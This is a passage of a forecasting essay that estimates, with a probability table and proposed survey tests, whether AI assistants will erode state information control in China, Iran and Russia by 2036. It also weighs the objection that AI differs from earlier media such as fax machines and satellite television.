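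Other features of AI assistants should help states control information. A government has few suppliers to control, and companies can identify their users. Automated filters make it easy to check every answer. State propaganda also gets into the training text of foreign models, and Roberts says that Russia has put many websites online so that developers will collect them. American assistants sometimes apply authoritarian countries' restrictions to users elsewhere, which the Oversight Board calls "censorship-by-proxy", according to Fortune.

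The timing also counts against the optimists, at least in China. The country began blocking ChatGPT about three months after its launch, before many people there could have come to rely on it.

The table gives estimates for the ten years to the end of 2036. They are judgements, and another careful reader could halve or double the smaller ones.

| Claim about AI assistants | Starting point | China | Iran | Russia | Average of the three |
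|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 70% | 25% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Control | 12.5% | 3% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Regime | 8% | 1% | 7% | 4% | 4% |

A survey in late 2036 could settle the reach claim. Interviewers would ask people which assistants they had used in the past week and what they had asked, using a method that conceals individual answers. Researchers would then put a sample of the same questions to the same assistants from inside the country. The claim is true if at least 10% of adults had received information that their government tries to block. The probabilities for Iran and Russia are below 88% because the main foreign companies stay out of both countries, and because people may use assistants mostly for work. These probabilities assume that somebody runs the survey. If nobody does, the claim will be marked "impossible to judge", as the claim about VPNs in China was.

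To confirm the control claim, researchers would need to repeat the survey every year from 2032 to 2036 and find each time that most adults regularly got such information from assistants. Iran has the highest figure because its government probably lost control for about three years from 2022. China has the lowest because it has spent three decades improving its controls and has a popular domestic substitute for every blocked assistant. If a government stopped trying to block anything, researchers could not judge the claim, as happened with fax machines in the Soviet Union.

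Each regime estimate is the product of two guesses. The first is the chance that the government falls or liberalises within ten years for any reason: 8% in China, 40% in Iran and 25% in Russia. The second is a one-in-six chance that sound research then finds that AI assistants played a measurable part. Such research takes time. The VK study appeared nine years after the Russian protests, and the thesis on Radio Liberty 25 years after Yeltsin's election. The test should therefore allow until 2046 for the evidence, though the political change must come by 2036.

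### If AI is not like earlier media

One could object that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI assistants. Radio, fax machines and websites carried finished messages, whereas an assistant answers follow-up questions and can carry out tasks. If it becomes better than any engineer at finding holes in a filter, the failures of satellite television may not predict how it will fare. Amodei takes roughly this view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that people had once hoped social media would dissolve authoritarian governments, and that "it turns out not to". But he said AI is a different technology, and that a second attempt, informed by that experience, is "worth a try".

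The objection is reasonable, and the small number of cases makes it harder to dismiss. But the technologies that Wohlstetter, Murdoch and Clinton discussed also differed from earlier ones in real ways. Fax machines did not need a broadcaster, satellites did not need a local station, and the internet let anyone publish. Governments responded by controlling something else. They will also have AI to search for holes in their filters, and a request cannot get through a disconnected cable, however well the AI reasons.

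Doubt about whether earlier media are the right comparison widens the range of estimates in both directions. If there is a 30% chance that they are the wrong comparison, and in that case assistants would have a 40% chance of ending state control in one of the three countries, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 17%. That is more than twice the table's 7%. A reader who thinks AI is different because machines will replace reluctant enforcers might use 1% instead of 40%, which gives about 5%.

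Optimistic predictions of this kind could fail before 2036. They require most adults in a country to regularly get blocked information from assistants for five years in a row, which cannot happen in time unless it has begun by early 2032.
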